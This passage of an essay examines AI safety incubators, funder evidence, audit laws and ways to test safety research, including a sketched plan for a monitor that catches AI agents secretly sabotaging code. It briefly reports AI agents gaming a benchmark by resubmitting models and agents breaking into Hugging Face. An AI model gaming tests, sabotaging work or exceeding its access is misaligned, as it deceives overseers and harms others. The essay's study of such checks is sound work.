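Seldon is itself a startup. People who funded its second batch through Manifund received a SAFE, which gives them a claim on shares in Seldon, not in the individual companies. They could profit if enough of those companies do well, whereas donors to Catalyze could not. This gives Seldon a reason to stay involved with the companies for years, but also a reason to prefer a profitable company to a more useful one. Seldon lists drifting away from important safety problems among the main ways its program could fail.

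The batch ended with a Demo Day on April 16, 2026. Seldon Lab advertised six teams, including companies working on automatic cyber defense for critical infrastructure, new ways to control AI models, and cheaper ways to observe what models do. In the same announcement, it claimed that its first batch had raised over $10 million, sold to Anthropic and xAI, and appeared in *TIME* and the *Wall Street Journal*.

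When Charbel-Raphael Segerie asked on Manifund what difference Seldon had made to these companies, cofounder Esben Kran gave a more specific answer than most programs do. He said Seldon had brought the companies at least $565,000 of direct investment that they would not otherwise have received. That is under 6% of the $10 million. He also credited Seldon with the success of one company's funding round, which the company had confirmed, and with helping companies write a safety purpose into their legal registration. He believed Seldon had kept out an investor who might have had a 40% chance of ruining a company's mission.

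The $565,000 is a minimum, and advice can matter without bringing in money. But Kran also said that Seldon had changed the companies' direction less than it might have, because the founders had strong opinions. He still thought its impact was far higher than an equivalent nonprofit accelerator's, but he gave no figures for one.

### GovAI's salary for people who may not launch

GovAI's residents spend a year finding and testing an idea, then launching it as a new organization or as a project inside an existing one. GovAI publishes ideas that need a founder, such as a group that would quickly draft safety standards for governments and companies to adopt, and another that would place security engineers in hospitals and water systems. People can also propose their own ideas.

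A resident in Washington typically earns $80,000 to $180,000, so one place costs $230,000 to $330,000 including the $150,000 in seed money. That is roughly two to three times what Coordinal raised for two founders. GovAI raises the seed money from partner funders and can arrange for another nonprofit to handle payroll and legal work.

GovAI counts a deliberate decision not to launch as a proper end to the year. A resident who finds a fatal flaw in month five still has a salary and seven months to try something else. Mehta, by contrast, was spending $5,000 a month of his savings when he made similar decisions. In Manso's theory, people explore more when an early failure doesn't end their support, and GovAI's terms protect residents in this way for up to a year. Flagship's scientists have more security because they can move to another company in the firm and their pay has no fixed end date.

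It is too early to tell whether residents will use this freedom. GovAI mentions two organizations, Trajectory Labs and the Safe AI Forum, but they were started by alumni of its earlier programs, so they don't show what residents will do. It would help if GovAI later published how many residents decided not to launch, and why. If nearly all of them launch, either GovAI will have chosen unusually good ideas or residents will have felt expected to start something.

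### Meeting a cofounder in two weeks

AI Safety Founders had about a week to prepare its sprint. After learning that it had funding, it chose to launch a program in San Francisco that it had not yet designed. Public announcements brought five sign-ups in two days, three of them spam. The team then wrote to suitable people individually, which worked much better. It ended up with 30 participants and had more good applicants than places.

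This account dates from December 2, 2026, the day before the sprint was due to start, so it covers the recruiting but not the matching. The organizer promised to share lessons later. Writing to selected people fills a program quickly, but with candidates the organizers already know or can easily find. Refine's organizer regretted recruiting so close to the existing field, though a sprint for founders may have less need for new kinds of people than a search for new theories.

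BlueDot Impact's *Incubator Week* is based on the opposite assumption, that most people have already met their future cofounder. It asks applicants to bring a friend or colleague, gives each pair five days to work on a real problem, and may then grant them up to $200,000 within two weeks. Coordinal's history supports the caution about founding with strangers, though it is a single case. The two programs could easily test this by reporting how many of their pairs are still together after a year.

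### Other programs and investors

Programs also differ in how far along a founder must be to join. The directory *Founder Toolkit* describes Entrepreneur First's defensive technology program as an incubator for people who think technology is often the best protection against technological risks. TamperSec names the program as a backer.

Halcyon Futures looks for leaders from business, policy and academia and helps them take on ambitious AI safety projects. According to a different edition of the *Founder Toolkit*, Halcyon helped launch the AI safety organizations Goodfire and Transluce. Because it recruits people who are already leaders, its graduates would tend to be impressive even if the program didn't help them.

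Geoff Ralston, a former president of Y Combinator, started the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund in 2025. The Tech Portal's *Y Combinator’s Geoff Ralston launches 'Safe AI Fund'* (2025) reports that he invests $100,000 through SAFEs with a $10 million valuation cap. When the cap applies, that buys 1% of a company, whereas Y Combinator gets 7% for its first $125,000. Ralston holds weekly office hours and tries to prepare companies to enter Y Combinator or raise more money, so his fund suits founders who already intend to sell something.

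Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, hosts three to six teams for six months after they have decided what to build. It gives them desks, an adviser and introductions to funders, but no money, and it takes no equity. A founder could therefore try out a partner with BlueDot, test an idea at GovAI and build the organization at Constellation. All three programs might then list the same organization among their results.

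### How much the results show

This overlap already makes the results hard to add up, since Catalyze and Seldon can both claim Luthien. TamperSec's founder had been working on it full-time since September 2024, two months before Catalyze's pilot began, and he also had support from a training program, a grantmaker and Entrepreneur First. Catalyze therefore did not cause TamperSec to exist, though it may have helped him a great deal.

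Money raised is a weak proxy for safety, and some of these figures are also weak evidence of independent approval. The donors who funded Catalyze's graduates came from a circle Catalyze had assembled, so their gifts partly reflect Catalyze's skill at making introductions. BlueDot reports that its 50 participants raised over $10 million in external funding, which is a better measure of independent approval because it excludes BlueDot's own grants. Neither BlueDot nor Seldon reports how its total was divided, so one large investment could account for most of either total.

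Press coverage mainly shows that the work made a good story. Sales to Anthropic and xAI are stronger evidence that a product works, because these companies have the skill to reject a bad one. However, sales do not necessarily show that a product reduces serious harm.

Participants' ratings may overstate a program's value. After the online part of Catalyze's pilot, 66% of participants said the time had been at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done, and 85% said so after London. The second part may have been better, but people who hadn't found a partner or whom Catalyze hadn't invited had left by then, and they were probably the least satisfied. The estimate of 11 months saved also depends on founders' guesses about how fast they would have moved without help. Refine's participants praised their program too, though its organizer judged it a failure.

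The people who vouch for these programs are often close to them. Kidd disclosed that he was an unpaid adviser to Catalyze and had helped found the London office it planned to use. Akshyae Singh, who strongly endorsed Seldon on Manifund, had hosted a cofounder event for AI Safety Founders with Seldon's two founders. The best-informed people in a small field will usually have such ties, so their opinions are useful but can't replace a comparison between founders who went through the programs and founders who got no help.

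None of these programs has published such a comparison, and most of the cohorts are under two years old. In mid-2025, Coordinal had new funding, a grateful founder and a plausible plan, but it stopped work less than a year later.

### The organizers' case for moving quickly

Organizers can reasonably answer demands for better evidence by pointing to the urgency of the work. Catalyze argues that AI is advancing quickly while too few people are building safety organizations, and that existing groups can't grow fast enough to employ the researchers who want to join. GovAI writes that the field has more important work than organizations to do it, and more money for ambitious projects than ever before. If the most useful work has to happen in the next few years, a five-year study of incubators would arrive too late to influence it. A failed program costs a few hundred thousand dollars, but waiting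 might mean that a badly needed organization is never founded.

The argument is strongest for cheap trials like the one Kidd recommended, and weaker for large programs, which use people's time as well as money. Catalyze warned in its plan that talented participants might have done better work elsewhere. Mehta estimates that the jobs he did at Coordinal were worth close to $1 million a year at industry rates, most of it unpaid. He also doesn't share GovAI's optimism about funding, and advises caution about starting organizations while nonprofits effectively depend on one large funder. GovAI's residents have salaries and an institution to introduce them to donors, so GovAI and Mehta may each be right about the people they describe.

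Urgency also doesn't justify collecting less data, because a program can admit its next batch quickly and still keep records of the applicants it rejects.

### What a program could publish

Most of the missing information would take a few days of work a year to collect:

| What to publish | The mistake it would help prevent |
|---|---|
| What the highest-scoring rejected applicants were doing after one and two years | Crediting the program with organizations that would have started anyway |
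| Every closure and merger, with its date and the money spent | Counting organizations that no longer exist |
| Which cofounders are still working together | Treating a match as a lasting partnership |
| Funding for each organization, separating the program's own donors from others | Letting one large investment or friendly donors stand for the whole group |
| Other programs each organization attended, and whether it existed before | Counting the same success several times |
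| Targets set before the program, with the result for each | Reporting only the measures that turned out well |

Data on rejected applicants' outcomes would probably change opinions the most. If 14 of the 20 people a program admitted were running a safety organization two years later, but so were 10 of the 20 it almost admitted, the program could claim only about four extra founders. With groups this small, even that difference could be due to chance. The program should look up rejected applicants in company registers and on public websites as well as survey them, because people whose plans failed are less likely to reply.

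If only one program published all this, it would look worse than its competitors. Because the programs share many funders, those funders could remove the disadvantage by asking every program for the same records before renewing its grant. Programs could report closures without names so that founders would not fear for their reputations. Some founders would probably agree to disclose more, as Mehta did when he voluntarily published the details of his own failure.

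## What can stand in for market feedback in safety research

Better records from incubators would show which safety organizations survive and raise money, but not whether their research makes AI safer. Sales are less informative for a safety organization than for most companies, and an organization that sells nothing has to rely on other tests, each of which can be misleading.

### What a sale shows

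A sale shows that the buyer expects to gain more than the price, but much of the benefit of safety goes to people other than the buyer. Suppose an outside test would lower the chance of a serious accident by one in a thousand, and the accident would cost an AI company $2 billion and everyone else $50 billion. The test is worth $2 million to the company and $50 million to everyone else. If it costs $5 million, the company won't buy it, even though the test's total value is over ten times its price. Weak sales therefore don't show that safety work lacks value. Strong sales, such as those Seldon reports for its first companies, mostly show that the product solves a problem the buyer already has.

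An AI company that buys testing may also prefer a lenient tester. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate may end up "rubber stamping", as happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Testers who charge nothing also have a reason to soften their criticism, because the developer can refuse them access to its next model.

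*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. The researchers changed how auditors were hired and paid at some of the plants to reward accurate reporting. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment is strong evidence that the way auditors are hired and paid affects what they report. The researchers could compare an auditor's report with the actual emissions, but nobody can measure the risk from an AI model that directly.

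Defenders of selling safety work argue that customers force an organization to be useful. A bank that pays for a monitoring tool will complain when the tool misses an error and cancel if it keeps missing them, while a donor may never open the software. This argument is strongest when the buyer would suffer from the failure. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes two such buyers, large businesses that rely on an AI model for critical work and the insurers that cover them. Both would lose money if an auditor missed a serious fault. However, an insurer's loss is capped by the policy limit, so it has little reason to pay for tests aimed at disasters that would cost much more. Brundage and his coauthors think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they don't recommend a particular arrangement because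 there is so little evidence.

### What an audit law adds

A law can make AI companies buy scrutiny they would not otherwise choose. In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law covers companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. From January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. A company that doesn't can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

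The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) removes the most obvious reasons for an auditor to be lenient with an AI developer. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the auditor's report with appropriate redactions. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the audit rules don't stop it from hiring a more lenient one the next year.

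The auditor also checks compliance largely against a safety framework that the developer writes, including its definition of a dangerous capability, so a company could pass a strict audit of a weak framework. The law should still create customers for groups that can examine a developer's safety practices. This could perhaps happen before 2028, since Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit. The law does little for a group with a theory about how future models might fail. The Trump administration also strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers, so a group that builds its business on this law depends on the law lasting.

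### Organizations that chose other sources of money

The former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits. The nonprofit had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million goal when it launched. Some of its donors work at leading AI companies and, according to Brundage, want more accountability. AVERI can find out within a few years whether more companies accept audits and give auditors better access. Learning whether those audits prevent harm will take much longer.

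LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025, is developing an AI system to monitor other AI systems. BetaKit reports that LawZero chose to be a nonprofit to protect itself from market and government pressure. It has since secured C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments. LawZero plans to open an office in Berlin and build up computing power in Canada, and Canada's AI minister says the investment will strengthen the country's AI capacity. With two governments as major funders, LawZero is still exposed to government pressure, although these plans may also suit its research.

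Private donors have their own ties to the industry. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the nonprofit Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI had brought in Redwood to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Money for scrutinizing AI companies could therefore depend on how highly investors value those companies.

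Having investors doesn't guarantee market feedback either. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 new private AI research labs that had together raised $23 billion. Under 35% had released anything commercial, so at most ten could learn from customers. Most of these labs are not safety organizations, but Safe Superintelligence, which has reportedly raised $8 billion, says its only product will be a safe AI more capable than people. Until it has something to show, its investors rely on their opinion of its founders, much as donors to a research group do.

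Sampura Research, a nonprofit cofounded by former Google DeepMind employee Rishub Jain, wants to combine human reviewers and AI in a system that spots unsafe behavior by AI models. According to NDTV Profit, it has raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged, and has funding for 18 months of work. Sampura plans to publish a leaderboard ranking its system against AI alone and people alone. In a 2024 paper that Jain coauthored, the combination had only a modest advantage over AI alone, so Sampura could easily lose. That risk makes the leaderboard more informative than a progress report. Its main weakness is that Sampura will develop both the system and the benchmarks. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research center, also doubts that general benchmarks show much about particular uses, and points out that doctors test a drug for a specific illness, dose and type of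 patient.

### Five substitutes for customers

Use of a safety method by an AI developer or a government is the closest substitute for a sale. Even a free method takes staff time, so continued use suggests that it helps. A group with good contacts might arrange a trial within six months or a year. The trial can mislead if the user likes the method because it is easy to pass or makes good publicity. Changed decisions are better evidence, such as a developer delaying a release after a warning. Real use also exposes problems that are easy to overlook in a paper. For example, a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of honest sessions would produce about 500 false alarms a day at a company whose AI agents run 10,000 sessions daily.

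Independent replication shows whether a result depends on one team's choices. Rerunning the team's code may take only days, but it would repeat most of the team's mistakes. Another group learns much more by rebuilding the method from its written description and trying it on a different model, which could take one to three months. Funders would probably have to pay for this, because researchers usually get more credit for new results. A successful replication can still give false confidence if both groups use the same flawed test, and it can't show that the result matters.

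A blind test gives a method a clear chance to fail. An outside team trains some AI models to have a hidden flaw, such as writing insecure code for certain users, and the research group has to work out which models have it. Suppose the outside team flips a coin to decide whether each of 20 models gets the flaw, and the group passes if it gets at least 15 right. A group that guesses will pass about 2% of the time, while a group whose method is right 80% of the time will pass about 80% of the time. One retry with new models is worth allowing, because it raises these figures to about 4% and 96%. Ten attempts would give the guessing group a 19% chance of passing, so the funder should fix the number of attempts in advance.

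The group might be ready for such a test within a few months. Like the tests of the lie-detecting tool, this test can't show that the method would find a flaw that develops by itself in ordinary training. The outside team also may not think to plant the most dangerous kinds of flaws.

Expert review takes only weeks and works for any kind of research. It shows whether informed people can find a flaw in an argument. In the study by Scott and her coauthors, experts were fairly good at judging research-heavy ventures, but their judgments could be checked against how the ventures later did in the market. Reviewers of safety research may never learn whether they were right, and if they trained together they may all miss the same mistake. They should write their opinions separately before discussing them, and at least one should doubt the whole approach. A funder can also test the reviewers by sending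 them a paper in which it has planted a serious error. If most of them miss it, their approval of other papers is weak evidence that those papers are sound.

Technical milestones are the usual measure for a focused research organization, a nonprofit that gets several years of funding to build a specific tool or dataset, typically one too large for a university laboratory and not profitable enough for a company. Milestones show, often within a year, whether the team is building what it promised. They would suit a safety project with a well-defined product, such as a large collection of AI models with planted flaws that other groups could use for blind tests. They work poorly when the hardest part is deciding what to build.

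Milestones can also become obsolete, even if nobody games them. SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, was a standard measure of AI coding ability until OpenAI stopped relying on it in February 2026. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% of them had tests that rejected correct answers, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. A group whose next payment depended on that benchmark would have needed a new milestone, so a grant agreement should name someone who can replace milestones.

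### Cheaper tests with automated researchers

AI may lower the cost of some early tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known faults to fix in small AI models, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents invented training methods and saw their scores on three to five benchmarks for each fault, while the researchers kept one more benchmark hidden. For all ten faults, the model trained with the leading method scored better on the hidden benchmark than the original model.

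Each agent cost about $4 an hour in AI model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the computing for the training itself, while one researcher costs $1,200 for eight hours. The agents' best methods beat the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults for which the researchers had proposed something. But the comparison was unequal, because the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Two of the paper's three authors have ties to Anthropic, whose AI model ran the agents.

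The agents cheated on 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of those cases, they resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, which a limit on retries prevents in a blind test. Chen and colleagues also found that gains from improving a model on only one benchmark did not generalize. A funder should therefore use several tests and keep at least one hidden, whether people or agents do the research.

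A new safety group could use agents like these to try a hundred versions of a training method before hiring anyone. But the agents need a fault that somebody can already measure, so they would not help much with a theory about faults that have not appeared yet. Founders may also find that work existing AI systems can do at $4 an hour does not require a new organization.

### ARIA's planned organization

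A similar concern led the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder, to cancel a planned organization. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI program aimed to build AI systems with mathematical guarantees about their behavior. Its *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* invited people to develop a new organization that would do the program's machine-learning research with a single grant of £18 million. ARIA offered up to five teams three and a half months of funding to write full proposals. It then opened the main competition to everyone, including new founding teams, with a deadline of October 1, 2025.

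ARIA stopped the competition without choosing a winner. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), program director David Dalrymple explains that leading AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon have many of the abilities the new organization was supposed to develop, and that ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant. He mentioned this to a colleague, who asked why they didn't stop immediately, and ARIA's chief executive agreed. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the £18 million went instead to tools that help people and AI agents prove that software and other systems work correctly.

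The applicants lost months of work, but stopping after ARIA had founded the organization and it had hired staff would have wasted far more. Ordinary milestones might not have led to this decision, because the organization could have met all of them while producing something that AI companies were about to build anyway. Coordinal's founder had the same problem when AI companies added several of his features to their own products. Still, Dalrymple based his decision on a forecast, and nobody will find out what the organization would have achieved.

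ARIA now funds cybersecurity projects in much shorter steps. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes eight-week cycles in which teams build software with machine-checked proofs of its security and a separate team attacks each system. Two months can be long enough for a useful test here, because a successful attack is hard to explain away. ARIA also reserves the right to make no awards in a round, so it doesn't have to fund a weak project to spend its budget.

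### An 18-month plan with three tests

Suppose two researchers want to build a monitor that detects when an AI agent secretly sabotages the software it is writing. They and their funder could agree on the following plan. The figures are invented, and each person costs $200,000 a year including overheads.

| Stage | Budget | Test | Who runs the test | When the project stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
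| Months 1–4: two people build a rough monitor | $190,000 | The group sorts 20 recorded coding sessions into sabotaged and honest ones, after a coin flip decided each | A university team that the funder hires | It gets fewer than 15 right, then fails again on 20 new sessions |
| Months 5–10: four people build a full version | $560,000 | Another laboratory rebuilds the monitor from written instructions and tries it on a new AI model, with 100 sabotaged and 100 honest sessions | The other laboratory | It catches fewer than 60 sabotaged sessions, flags more than 5 honest ones, or catches fewer than 10 more than the newest public AI model does |
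| Months 11–18: five people prepare it for real use | $800,000 | An AI developer or government institute uses it for three months and secretly plants some sabotage | The host's security staff, and an outside reviewer who is free to publish | No host agrees by month 14, or the monitor misses over half the planted cases or raises more than 10 false alarms per 10,000 sessions |

As with drug trials, each stage costs more than the last and comes closer to real use. The group never sees the test sessions in advance, so it can't tune the monitor to them. The monitor is compared with the newest public model because of what happened at ARIA. If anyone can get nearly the same result by asking an ordinary AI model to look for sabotage, the group should stop even if its own monitor works.

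The host will need far fewer false alarms than the laboratory test allows. The group can make the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor will then miss more sabotage. The plan therefore requires it to catch only half the planted cases in the last stage. The host also has some power over the result and may be a company that would rather not publicize its problems, so the outside reviewer's right to publish should be in the contract before the trial starts.

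The whole plan costs $1.55 million, of which about $147,000 pays for outside testing. If the monitor has a 40% chance of passing the first test and then a 50% chance of passing the second, the funder can expect to spend about $574,000. The funder promises in advance to make the later payments if the group passes, so the founders don't have to look for another donor after a good result. The testers report a month before each stage ends, to avoid a gap in salaries. If the project stops early, everyone gets two more months' pay, which gives the founders less reason to argue with a bad result. This would cost $67,000 after the first stage or $133,000 after the second.

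Even if the monitor passes every test, the funder still has to judge how much its ability to catch planted sabotage would help against a more capable AI system. The funder should write down its reasons before the first payment, when it has no results to defend.

### When only experts can judge

Suppose two theorists want to work out when an AI system that behaves well in tests would still behave well if it could avoid getting caught. No experiment on today's models can settle this, so the funder can judge their work only through expert review. As in Manso's model, the threat of losing their salaries would push the theorists toward easier questions. The funder therefore promises both salaries for the full 18 months, which costs $600,000. The reviews determine whether the theorists keep the same topic.

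| Stage | What the theorists write | What four reviewers do | When the topic ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–6 | A precise claim, with a description of what would prove it wrong | Look for counterexamples separately, before comparing notes | Three reviewers find the same fatal flaw, and the theorists can't repair it within two months |
| Months 7–12 | A proof, or a detailed argument, for a simplified case | Check every step, and also check an unrelated paper in which the funder has planted an error | The argument fails and nobody can suggest a promising repair, or the simplified case leaves out the original danger |
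| Months 13–18 | A full paper, with at least one prediction that someone could test on future AI systems | Say whether they would use the result in their own work, and how | The grant ends, and the funder renews it only if two reviewers would use the result, including one who began as a skeptic |

The reviewers should include a mathematician from outside AI safety and someone who thinks the project is a mistake. If each of the four reviewers spends 20 hours on each of three reviews at $150 an hour, reviewing costs $36,000 and the whole plan costs $636,000, or $212,000 per stage. When a topic ends early, the theorists choose another and start again with a precise claim. They may have no finished paper by month 18, and the funder should not count that against them if they dropped the first topic for a good reason.

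A vote among four reviewers is weak evidence, so their written objections matter more than the count. One real counterexample should outweigh three favorable votes. The planted error gives the funder some idea of how carefully the reviewers read, though an error in a proof is easier to catch than a wrong assumption about how future AI systems will work.

This plan protects the funder less than the plan for the monitor does. The funder will have spent most of the money before it learns much about the theorists' work, so its main decision is whom to fund. It can at least improve its later choices by asking each reviewer to estimate the probability that another research group will build on the result within three years. After several such grants, it could compare the estimates with what happened and see which reviewers did better than guessing.
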